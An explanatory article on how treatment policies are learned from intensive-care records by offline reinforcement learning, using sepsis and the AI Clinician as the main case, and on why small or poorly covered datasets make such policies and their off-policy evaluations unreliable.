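# Reliability of treatment policies learned from small or noisy patient records

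## How is a treatment policy learned from patient records?

A treatment policy is a rule that assigns to each patient condition either a treatment or a probability for each of several treatments. Hospital protocols are policies written by committees, but researchers also compute policies from records of how doctors treated past patients. Most use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose results arrive late. Its applications include chemotherapy, insulin treatment, mechanical ventilation and fluid dosing in sepsis.

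Reinforcement learning normally works by trial and error: a program acts, observes the result, adjusts its policy and acts again. Researchers call this online learning because the program collects its own data as it learns. Mistakes do no harm in a video game, but on a hospital ward this method would mean giving patients treatments that a half-trained program chose partly to see what happens. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rule this out, and Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, consider the risk unjustifiable outside a formal trial. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, describe the growing use of online learning in mobile health, where the stakes are lower because a poor choice is usually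 just an unhelpful message.

In intensive care, a program has to learn a treatment policy through offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of past records and runs no new trials during learning. The program therefore cannot test its guesses. If every patient in a certain condition received a drug, the records contain no direct evidence of what would have happened without it.

The best-known source of such records is MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a public database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes version III, which holds vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, fluid balance and survival for over 40,000 patients admitted between 2001 and 2012. Version IV covers 2008 to 2019. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record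 dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports 73,181 intensive-care stays by 50,920 patients in one release, and *M3*, a 2026 paper on querying the database with language models, reports 94,458 stays in the current one. The two versions share a hospital and several years of admissions, so a policy trained on one and tested on the other has not been tested at a different hospital.

### One patient as a decision process

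Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. In septic shock, its severe form, fluids alone cannot maintain blood pressure, so doctors add vasopressors, drugs that raise it. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, puts hospital mortality in septic shock above 40%. It describes the traditional routine as fluids first, then vasopressors if the mean arterial pressure stays below about 65 mmHg. How to balance fluids and vasopressors is still disputed, which is largely why sepsis became the standard test problem for learned treatment policies.

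Suppose a man of 66 comes into intensive care with pneumonia and a mean arterial pressure of 58. His doctors revise his fluids and vasopressors every four hours, 14 times in all. His record, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Hour | State (a few of its variables) | Treatment over the next four hours | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pressure 58, lactate 4.1 | 600 mL fluid, no vasopressor | 0 |
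| 4 | Pressure 61, lactate 3.6 | 150 mL fluid, low-dose vasopressor | 0 |
| 8 | Pressure 67, lactate 2.4 | 40 mL fluid, low-dose vasopressor | 0 |
| … | … | … | 0 |
| 52 | Pressure 78, lactate 1.1 | No fluid, no vasopressor | +100 (alive at 90 days) |

The formal version of this table is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states *s*, a set of treatments *a* (called actions in the general literature), and a transition probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that a patient in state *s* who receives treatment *a* is in state *s′* one step later. It also has a reward *r*, a number that scores an outcome, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$.

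The discount factor, γ, sets the scale of all the values calculated with it. The man's reward of 100 for surviving comes 13 steps after his first treatment. At hour 0, that reward is worth 0.99¹³ × 100, or about 88, with γ = 0.99, and about 51 with γ = 0.95. Policy values from two papers with different discount factors are therefore not comparable.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and treatment. Whether it holds depends on what the researcher includes in the state. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) ask whether the state should include the last dose of a vasopressor, the cumulative dose, or each time the patient received it. The answer varies with the clinical problem, and no statistical test can confirm that the state contains everything that influenced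 both the doctors' choices and the outcome.

### From records to Q-values

The first step is to estimate the behaviour policy, which is the probability that clinicians chose each treatment in a given patient state. The simplest method is to count. If clinicians gave low-dose vasopressor in 120 of the 400 recorded steps for a state, its estimated probability in that state is 0.3.

The second thing is a Q-value for each pair of state and treatment. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total future reward to expect from giving treatment *a* in state *s* and following policy π from then on. Nobody can read it off a single row of the table, because the reward in almost every row is zero. The Bellman equation gets round this by expressing each Q-value through the ones that come after it:

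$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^{\pi}(s',a')$$

The term $r(s,a)$ is the reward at this step. The outer sum runs over the states the patient might reach next, each weighted by its probability. The inner sum averages the Q-values of the treatments available in each state, weighted by how often π would choose them. Multiplying by γ discounts all later rewards by one step.

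That equation evaluates a policy somebody already has. To find the best one, replace the inner average with a maximum, on the supposition that the best available treatment will follow at every later step:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')$$

The best policy then picks, in each state, the treatment with the highest Q\*. Q-learning is a way to approach Q\* without knowing the transition probabilities. It goes through the recorded steps one at a time, each consisting of a state, a treatment, a reward and a next state, and after each one makes a small correction:

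$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

The bracketed term is the gap between a new estimate (the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the best next treatment) and the old one. The learning rate α sets the fraction of this gap that each update closes. For example, suppose the treatment in the row for hour 4 has a Q-value of 40, the best Q-value in the next state is 60, and α is 0.1. The new estimate is 0 + 0.99 × 60 = 59.4, so the gap is 19.4 and the Q-value rises to 41.94. Over many passes through the records, the +100 at the end of the stay comes to affect the Q-values of the decisions at the start.

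Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) state in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that, for the simple tabular form of this procedure to reach the right answer, the data must include every pair of state and treatment infinitely often. Hospital records don't meet this condition. The maximum in the bracket is taken over every treatment on the list, including any that no doctor gave in that state, and the Q-values for those treatments are not based on any recorded outcome.

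### One choice or many, copying or improving

A researcher can study a single treatment choice without these methods, by comparing patients who received one treatment with similar patients who received the other. Even this is difficult, because sicker patients get more treatment and also die more often (the usual example of confounding). A sequence of choices is harder to study because the effect of fluid given at hour 0 depends on what the doctors do at hour 4, and because fluid that raises blood pressure today can accumulate in the tissues and damage organs later. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that each decision affects both the patient's future health and the treatment options that remain.

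The number of possible treatment sequences also grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 25 treatments to choose from at each of 14 steps, there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ sequences, so no database could contain a fair sample. The Bellman equation makes the problem tractable by splitting sequences into single steps and pooling all patients who pass through the same state. This pooling is valid only if the Markov assumption holds, meaning that patients in the same state are alike in whatever matters for the outcome.

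Behaviour cloning is a much less ambitious method that copies clinicians' decisions. It trains a model to predict which treatment they would have given in each state. Because it doesn't use rewards to judge which treatments are better, it can at best reproduce current practice.

Even a policy learned by copying can accumulate mistakes over a long sequence of decisions. Levine and colleagues describe a known result for a clone that has learned from perfect examples and errs with probability ε on states like those in its training data. The best upper bound on its expected number of mistakes over *H* steps grows with *H*²ε. If the learner could collect new examples in the states its own choices lead to, the bound would grow only with *H*ε. For 14 steps and an error rate of 2%, the two bounds are 3.9 and 0.28 mistakes, ignoring a constant. The first is larger because an early mistake can put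 the patient in a condition that is rare in the training data, where further mistakes are more likely. These are worst-case figures, and a clone may do far better in practice.

Offline reinforcement learning is used to find a treatment policy that gives better outcomes than the doctors' decisions in the records, so the policy has to differ from those decisions in some cases. Each difference depends on a prediction of how patients would have done on a treatment that most of them did not receive.

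### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, set the pattern for the field. Raghu and colleagues had already applied a neural-network form of Q-learning to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, with the same grid of doses, according to the review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*. But the AI Clinician reached a medical audience and came with public code, and its developers made a strong claim about it.

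Komorowski and colleagues took 17,083 admissions with sepsis from MIMIC-III and used 80% of them for learning. They described each patient by 48 variables in four-hour steps, for up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. A clustering algorithm grouped these four-hour records into 750 states, and the team added two end states, death and discharge. They divided fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, which makes 25 treatments and 18,750 pairs of state and treatment. The reward was +100 for a patient alive at 90 days and −100 for one who had died, with a discount factor γ of 0.99.

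The team estimated the transition probabilities by counting, and left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times so that the policy would choose among treatments doctors gave reasonably often. In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reported that clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, which means they had chosen it 5% of the time or less in the other 237.

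Because the team had the probabilities, they could use policy iteration instead of Q-learning. Policy iteration computes the Q-values of a starting policy, switches each state to the treatment with the highest Q-value, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The team built 500 models from different random splits and clusterings and kept the one with the best lower confidence bound on the held-out 20%. They then tested it on a second database of 79,073 admissions to 128 American intensive-care units, for which they had to use death in hospital as the outcome instead of death within 90 days.

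On that second database, they used off-policy evaluation to estimate a median value of 56.9 for the clinicians' policy and 84.5 for the AI Clinician, on the scale from −100 to +100. Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's results from patients whom doctors treated under the old one. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid on average and more vasopressor, which would have put patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations.

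Gottesman and colleagues' 2018 paper gave a rough way to convert these values into mortality rates, which multiplies the average reward at a given mortality by the discount for an average stay. With stays of about 14 steps, as in the Boston data, 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of roughly 18%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in hospital. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to roughly 2%. A somewhat different length of stay would shift both numbers. Still, it is more likely that the AI Clinician's estimate is too high than that a policy for two familiar treatments would save almost everyone, especially since the AI Clinician paper notes that 10 to 15 years of attempts at new treatments had all failed to reduce sepsis deaths.

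Komorowski and colleagues called for prospective trials from the start, and in their 2019 reply they described the system as a proof of concept, far from ready for use as a medical device. By then, well over a dozen preprints had reused their sepsis dataset. Frost and colleagues note that its four-hour time step is now standard in this research.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

According to the abstract of the AI Clinician paper, the value of the system's choices is "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians' choices. "Reliably" can mean at least three things here, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

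A policy is *good* if patients treated under it would do better than they do now. It is *stable* if the learning procedure would have recommended much the same treatments from slightly different data or processing. The *estimate of its value is right* if the number in the paper is close to what patients would experience under the policy.

Gottesman and colleagues encountered all three problems in their 2018 experiments on 19,275 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm scored minimal treatment higher even though the records had almost no examples of it for these patients. To test stability, they sorted patients into 100 states with a clustering algorithm that starts from random positions,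 then repeated the process four times with new starting positions. The patients and the learning method stayed the same, yet the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatments. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%.

One of the paper's methods estimated the learned policy's value at about 70 by simulating outcomes from a model fitted to the records. On the paper's scale, with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a policy under which every patient survived would score about 50 at the usual length of stay. To reach 70, the learned policy would have had to save every patient and also cut the average stay by more than half.

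A policy can easily have one of these properties without the others. A rule that never gives any drug is perfectly stable, but it leaves patients who need drugs untreated. The value of a rule that copies the clinicians is easy to estimate, because the records show the results of following it, but it wouldn't be expected to improve on their care. And a policy might be excellent even though the estimate of its value is almost useless, because hardly any recorded patients received the treatments it recommends.

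The quality of the policy is what matters to a patient, and it is the hardest of the three to observe. Zhao (2026) warns in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a high score on a historical dataset is not evidence that a policy will improve care. Yet when Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in health care published between 2016 and 2026, they found that 45 relied on past records alone. Three of the others had tested their policies in a prospective trial with patients, and two had used a simulator.

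## Why does a small dataset produce an unreliable policy?

The evidence for recommending a treatment in a given patient state comes from the patients who received it in that state, and there are often very few of them. The AI Clinician learned from about 13,700 admissions, which is more patients than most clinical trials enrol, but it compared 25 treatments in each of 750 patient states, while a trial usually compares two or three treatments in total.

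### Counting records per treatment

*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) reports that sepsis stays in MIMIC-III last 13.27 four-hour steps on average, so 13,700 patients supply roughly 180,000 recorded steps. An even split among the 18,750 pairs of state and treatment gives fewer than ten steps per pair. Even this count overstates the evidence, because all of a patient's steps share a single outcome. At the 23% mortality in the same paper's data, the training set contains about 3,100 deaths, or one for every six pairs.

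Doctors don't choose all treatments equally often. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its public code and checked how often doctors had given the treatments it recommended. One state occurred 632 times in the training records, and its patients had mostly normal readings. The doctors' most common choice, in 161 cases, was 30 mL of fluid (about enough to keep a drip open) and no vasopressor. The learned policy recommended 848 mL of fluid plus a vasopressor, which doctors had given 6 times.

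All six patients who received the aggressive treatment survived, compared with 148 of the 161 (92%) who received the usual treatment. Six cases were just enough to pass the AI Clinician's five-record filter. But if the true survival rate with the aggressive treatment were also 92%, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time. Even if the true rate were 61%, all six would survive one time in twenty. One patient in this state was a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery. The extra fluid would probably have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs.

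The same thing happened in many other states. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which doctors had chosen the recommended treatment least often. The records held an average of 6.4 examples of that treatment per state, compared with 154.5 of the most common treatment. These states account for 26% of the recorded steps.

### Picking the best of many noisy estimates

The learning procedure picks the treatment with the highest estimated Q-value, even if that estimate comes from only six patients who happened to do well. It doesn't treat estimates based on few records as weaker evidence. Picking the highest estimate causes a predictable error even when each separate estimate is unbiased.

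Suppose a state has *K* treatments with the same true value *q*, and the records contain *n* patients for each. The average outcome for a treatment is *q* plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where σ is the standard deviation of individual outcomes. The highest average will usually belong to a treatment whose error is positive. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, its expected value is

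$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat{q}_a\right] = q + m_K \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $m_K$ is the expected largest of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.97 for 25 draws. With σ = 0.4 and 10 patients per treatment, the best-looking treatment appears about 0.25 better than it is. With 1,000 patients per treatment, it appears about 0.025 better. Researchers call this maximization bias, and it takes a hundred times as many patients to make it ten times smaller.

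When 20% of patients die, survival scored as 1 or 0 has a standard deviation of 0.4. The normal formula is too crude for ten patients because an average survival score can't exceed 1, but the exact calculation also shows that chance can easily make a treatment look better than it is. If 25 treatments are equally good and each is given to ten patients, there is a 94% chance that all ten patients will survive on at least one treatment.

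When all the treatments are equally good, the value estimate is wrong but the choice of treatment does no harm. Hospital records are riskier because *n* varies so much between treatments. With 6.4 records for a rare treatment and 154.5 for a common one, the standard error is about five times as large for the rare one. Rare treatments therefore produce most of the extremely high and extremely low estimates, and a policy that picks the highest estimate selects from the high ones.

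For example, suppose usual care saves 92% of patients in some state, and doctors have also tried five other treatments there, six times each, with a true survival rate of 80%. There is a 78% chance that all six patients survive on at least one of the five. The policy would then recommend that treatment, and 12 more of every 100 patients would die than under usual care. A bias toward rare treatments may also explain why Ji and colleagues' policy recommended vasopressors so often. Usual care involved no vasopressor in 99 of their 100 states, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 states, with a large dose in 49 of those.

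A few rare treatments can inflate a policy's estimated survival rate. Choudhary and colleagues built a simulator from about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients, largely following the AI Clinician's design. When they allowed any treatment that doctors had given more than 5 times in a given state, the best policy kept 96% of simulated patients alive, compared with 77% in the real records. Raising the threshold to 20 reduced this to 88%. They suspect that the 96% policy relies on rare treatments that happened to turn out well. When they removed treatments at random, results varied more with the lower threshold, which fits that explanation. The 88% may still be too high, because they tested the policy in the same simulator they used to find it.

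Noise affects the ranking most when the treatments hardly differ, which may be normal in sepsis. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, built models to predict changes in the severity of patients' illness. Including the doctors' treatment decisions as inputs did not significantly improve the predictions. Park and colleagues suggest, on preliminary results, that doctors' choices may vary too little to have measurable effects. Alternatively, the effects themselves may be small. Either way, such records are a poor basis for ranking 25 combinations of doses.

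### How errors reach earlier decisions

In Q-learning, each Q-value depends on the highest Q-value at the next step. This use of one estimate to compute another is called bootstrapping, and it carries errors back along with the rewards. If every maximum adds an overestimate *b*, the total at the first of 14 decisions is

$$b\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{13}) \approx 13.1\,b \quad \text{for } \gamma = 0.99$$

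An overestimate of 2 points per decision, on a scale from −100 to +100, adds up to 26 points at admission. Real errors vary and some cancel out, but taking a maximum biases them upward.

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tried to limit this overestimation in their neural-network policy. They used double Q-learning, in which one network selects the best next treatment and a second network, an older copy of the first, supplies that treatment's Q-value. If one network overestimates a treatment's value, the other is then less likely to do the same. The remedy can only be partial because both networks learn from the same patients.

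A different problem arises when no patient in a given state received a particular treatment. In a table of Q-values, the cell for that state and treatment is empty, and the researcher can forbid the treatment. A neural network still returns a Q-value by extending patterns from other patients, and the error in that value is called extrapolation error. If the value is too high, the records contain nothing to correct it, so the maximum over treatments selects it and bootstrapping passes the overestimate back to earlier decisions.

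Riachi and colleagues cite work by Fujimoto and colleagues showing that this can happen even when all the training data come from an optimal policy. More patients reduce maximization bias, but they reduce extrapolation error only if doctors treated some of them differently from the patients already in the data.

### Coverage and the theory of sample size

In theoretical work, the coverage coefficient (or concentrability coefficient) measures how well the records match a new policy. Let μ(*s*,*a*) be the share of recorded steps in which a patient in state *s* received treatment *a*, and let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the share there would be if policy π made the decisions. The coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

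$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

A policy that copies the doctors exactly has *C* = 1, and one that uses a treatment with no records has an infinite *C*. In Ji and colleagues' example, the policy always gives patients in one state a treatment that doctors gave in 6 of 632 steps in that state. If patients reached that state as often under the policy as they did under the doctors, *C* would be at least 105.

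A short calculation connects *C* to the number of records. With *n* recorded steps in total, a pair has about *n*μ(*s*,*a*) of them, so the error in its estimate is around $\sigma/\sqrt{n\mu(s,a)}$. The next step is to average these errors, weighting each by how often the policy would use the pair. For a policy that picks one treatment in each of *S* states, the average satisfies

$$\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,\mu(s,a)}} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{S\,C}{n}}$$

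With 750 states, 180,000 steps and σ = 0.4, the bound is about 0.026 for *C* = 1 and 0.26 for *C* = 105. To bring its bound down to 0.026, the second policy would need 105 times as many records. The actual average error would be smaller, because the bound is an upper limit and 105 comes from an unusually bad state. However, the bound covers only a single step. A crude bound for the whole stay multiplies it by the number of steps, so the number of records needed for a given error grows with the square of the length of treatment. Sharper analyses find a weaker dependence on length.

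The bound also grows with the number of states. A neural network can still fail even if its form is exactly right, although many hope it will avoid this growth by learning from similar states. Suppose the value of a drug is a straight-line function of its dose, the records contain doses of 0 and 1, and the policy chooses a dose of 2. The line gives Q(2) = 2Q(1) − Q(0), so independent errors of 1 point at the two recorded doses become an error of √5, or about 2.2 points. If bootstrapping repeats this extrapolation over five decisions, with independent errors each time, the error reaches about 56 points.

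Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What Are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case. In the problems they constructed, the value of every policy is exactly linear in known features and the data cover those features well, yet estimating a policy's value still takes a number of records that is exponential in the number of steps. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, proved a similar result for learning a good policy, even when *C* is finite and the researcher's set of candidate models includes the true value function. These proofs rule out any general guarantee that a suitable model makes up for poor data, but nobody has shown that sepsis treatment is as hard as the constructed problems.

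### How many simulated patients are enough?

In a simulator, researchers can test a learned policy on new patients. *EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) does this with eight invented diseases, each with 16 hidden disease states and 16 possible treatments. The policy chooses treatments based on eight noisy symptoms and has at most eight attempts to bring about remission. The maximum score is 100. Random treatment averages about 0, and a simulated doctor averages about 39. This doctor knows how well each treatment works on average but can't identify the patient's hidden state.

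Most of the training data imitated a randomized trial in which every treatment had some chance of selection, so coverage was much better than in hospital records. With 131,072 patients per disease, four of the methods beat the simulated doctor. Hargrave and colleagues then trained these four on smaller and smaller samples. A deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network and no conservative element, needed the fewest patients to beat the doctor, at 2,048. With fewer than 256, it did worse than random treatment. The largest real trial of this type had 2,876 patients, and a few hundred is more typical.

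The table gives average scores for the first of the eight diseases. On that disease, the simulated doctor scored 47.8 and random treatment scored 8.3. CQL, IQL and TD3+BC are conservative methods, designed to avoid treatments with little support in the data or give them lower estimated values.

| Method | 2,048 trial patients | 131,072 trial patients | Patients treated by the simulated doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
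| DQN | 52.9 | 77.0 | −59.6 |
| CQL | 38.1 | 79.4 | 54.3 |
| IQL | 25.5 | 76.5 | 42.6 |
| TD3+BC | 15.4 | 71.3 | 49.5 |

The last column is the most relevant to hospital records. The simulated doctor gave better care than the randomized trial did but varied its treatments less. DQN trained on the doctor's records scored far below random treatment. Hargrave and colleagues attribute the low score to overoptimism about situations missing from the data (extrapolation error). Two of the conservative methods beat the doctor, by 6.5 and 1.7 points.

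Conservative methods did worse than DQN with 2,048 trial patients, where coverage was good. Tuning may be part of the reason. For IQL, the best number of training steps was almost proportional to dataset size, so a number that suits a large dataset can cause overfitting on a small one. The results were also unstable. TD3+BC averaged 15.4 over four training runs, with a standard deviation of 50.9.

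2,048 is not a target for real studies, because it depends on the number of treatments, the noise in the symptoms and other factors. Hargrave and colleagues expect real care to be harder than their simulation, and a stay with 14 decisions is longer than any of their episodes.

Since variety of treatment matters so much, it would help to measure it before training. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2021) proposed a way to do this in *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They fit a model of the behaviour policy and check how widely its choices vary in each state. They tested the idea on 28 datasets from simulated robots and industrial control, not on patients. They warn that the measure tends to overstate variety in states with few records, where a hospital would most need an accurate measure.

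### The sickest patients and other small groups

A large dataset can still contain few records of the patients who most need good decisions. Raghu and colleagues compared their policy with doctors' choices at three levels of the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure. At low and medium scores, the policy, like the doctors, used vasopressors sparingly. At scores above 15, doctors used vasopressors heavily, while the policy recommended less aggressive treatment. They thought the likely reason was that "only very few data points are available in this regime", and suggested that it might be unwise to rely on the policy for such patients. Their mortality figures also gave reason for caution, because mortality was lowest when the doctors' doses matched the policy's at medium scores, but not at high scores.

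Riachi and colleagues report that Gottesman and colleagues instead blamed the lack of untreated severe cases. The reward function also penalized signs of organ failure, so aggressive treatment became associated with low rewards.

More severe cases would help if the problem was a shortage of them. But if the problem was a lack of untreated cases, another thousand patients treated in the usual way would not help, and no hospital could ethically withhold treatment to provide the comparison. The two explanations could both be true, but Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own policies, which suggests that having too few cases was not the only problem.

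Any under-represented group has a similar shortage of data. A group that makes up 5% of the AI Clinician's training set has about 680 patients and 9,000 recorded steps, or one step for every two pairs of state and treatment. A separate policy learned for this group would have standard errors about 4.5 times those for the full dataset. Pooling the group with everyone else gives more precise estimates, but they are right for the group only if its members respond to treatment as other patients do. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shared policy gives the same treatment to all patients whose recorded states are identical, even if their bodies respond differently. When Hargrave and colleagues added such individual differences to their simulator, CQL's average score fell from 77.4 to 60.5.

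An average score can also hide harm to a small group. If a policy improves the outcome by 1 point for 95% of patients and worsens it by 10 points for the other 5%, the average still rises by 0.45 points.

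## How can a policy be judged without giving it to patients?

Researchers can't test a treatment policy on held-out cases with known right answers, as they usually do with machine-learning models, because nobody knows how patients would have done on treatments they didn't receive. They rely instead on off-policy evaluation (OPE), which *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) describes as the typical way to screen out unsafe or ineffective policies. OPE methods reweight the recorded patients, predict outcomes with a model, or do both.

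### Reweighting the recorded patients

Importance sampling (IS) relies on patients whom doctors happened to treat as the new policy would have. If doctors gave the recommended treatment to a quarter of the patients in some state, each of those patients counts four times and the others don't count at all. Over a stay of *T* decisions, the weight of patient *i* is a product:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

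Here π is the new policy and $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy. If $G_i$ is the patient's discounted total reward, the estimate from *n* patients is

$$\hat{V}_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i$$

This estimate is unbiased (right on average over many datasets) under three conditions. Doctors must sometimes have given each treatment the policy might choose, the state must contain everything that affected both their choices and the outcome, and the researcher must know how likely doctors were to give each treatment. Hospital researchers have only estimates of those probabilities.

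Long stays are a problem because the ratios multiply. A 72-hour stay has 18 four-hour decisions. If the policy is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same treatment in the same state, a single disagreement with the doctors reduces a patient's weight to zero. If the policy and the doctors have a 50% chance of agreeing at each step, independent of the other steps, the share of patients who match throughout is 0.5¹⁸, or about 4 in a million. A dataset of 17,000 patients would most likely contain none. At 80% agreement, the share is 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8%, which is about 306 patients.

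Even those 306 would not count equally. A patient whose doctors had a 50% chance of choosing each treatment has a weight of 2¹⁸, or about 262,000. If the chance was 30% each time, the weight is about 9,800 times larger, so one patient with a run of unusual treatments can outweigh thousands of others.

Errors in the estimated probabilities multiply too. If the true probability is 0.30 at every step and the researcher estimates 0.25, the weight is about 27 times too large after 18 decisions. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that their model of doctors' choices in MIMIC-III was often least accurate at small probabilities, which produce large weights. When they calibrated the model by adjusting its probabilities to match observed frequencies, the largest weights grew.

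Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) keeps the estimate within the range of recorded outcomes, whereas plain importance sampling (IS) can return a survival rate of 300%. However, WIS is biased, and the bias shrinks only as the dataset grows. If only one patient's treatment matches the policy, the WIS estimate is that patient's outcome.

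Researchers often soften a deterministic policy before evaluating it, so that no patient has a weight of exactly zero. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) explains that the softened policy gives the recommended treatment with probability 1 − ε and spreads ε over the others, typically with ε = 0.01. But with 25 treatments, a disagreement still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than an agreement that was equally likely under the doctors, so mostly the same few patients dominate the estimate.

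The effective sample size (ESS) measures this concentration. The usual formula, from the statistician Leslie Kish, is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of patients when all weights are equal. If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, it is 3.9.

### How few patients remain

In their 2018 experiments, Gottesman and colleagues tested learned policies on 3,855 sepsis patients not used in training. On average, only 25 had a weight above zero. They called this count the effective sample size, but Kish's formula for effective sample size gives either the same number or a smaller one. The deterministic policy closest to the doctors, which always picks their most common treatment in each state, matched 167 patients.

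The matching patients also had unusually short stays, because a short stay gives the actual treatment fewer chances to differ from the policy. The 25 patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. The evaluation of three days of care therefore relied on patients whose records covered about 15 hours on average.

This selection can favour an absurd policy. When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, a weighted form of importance sampling ranked it above both the doctors' policy and the learned one. The only patients whose records matched this policy were those who had needed neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. In a large enough sample, a few very sick untreated patients would receive very large weights and correct the error, but a test set of this size may contain none.

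More recent work has the same difficulty. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, reported an effective sample size (ESS) of 1.9 for their policy on 500 held-out patients, with one patient carrying two-thirds of the total weight. They had capped the ratio for any single decision at 20, which affected 47% of the ratios. Having more patients doesn't necessarily help. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) found an ESS of 93.6 among 44,894 patients in a stroke registry.

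Researchers can check the weights by comparing patients who received different treatments. After correct reweighting, these groups should be similar in age, blood pressure and other recorded characteristics. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) applied this check to sepsis records and found that balance was achievable for only the first two time steps. Restricting the set of treatments improved the balance. Capping the weights or dividing them by their sum, the usual ways to control them, did not fix the later steps, because both methods add bias and so invalidate the check.

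### Predicting outcomes instead

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids weights altogether. It starts with a rough Q-function and repeatedly fits a new one to the targets

$$r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \hat{Q}(s',a')$$

across all the recorded steps. This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, so it contains no maximum over treatments. After enough rounds to cover a whole stay, the estimate of the policy's value is the average over patients' initial states:

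$$\hat{V}_{\text{FQE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_{1,i})\,\hat{Q}(s_{1,i},a)$$

Every patient contributes to fitted Q evaluation (FQE), including those whose doctors chose a different treatment from the policy's at hour 0. Lee et al. therefore distinguish the effective sample size of the weights from the number of records available to FQE.

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) still needs the Markov assumption, a complete state, a model flexible enough to represent the true Q-function, and records of the treatments that the policy would choose. If the records lack those treatments, the model extrapolates and FQE still returns an estimate, often a stable one. FQE can therefore fail without the wild estimates and tiny effective sample size that tend to appear when importance sampling has too little data.

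FQE can also repeat the learning algorithm's mistake. If six patients survived on a rare treatment by luck, the algorithm may recommend that treatment, and an evaluation that uses the same six patients will rate the recommendation highly. Evaluating on different patients prevents this but does not remove confounding, because the same kinds of patients received the same kinds of treatment in both groups.

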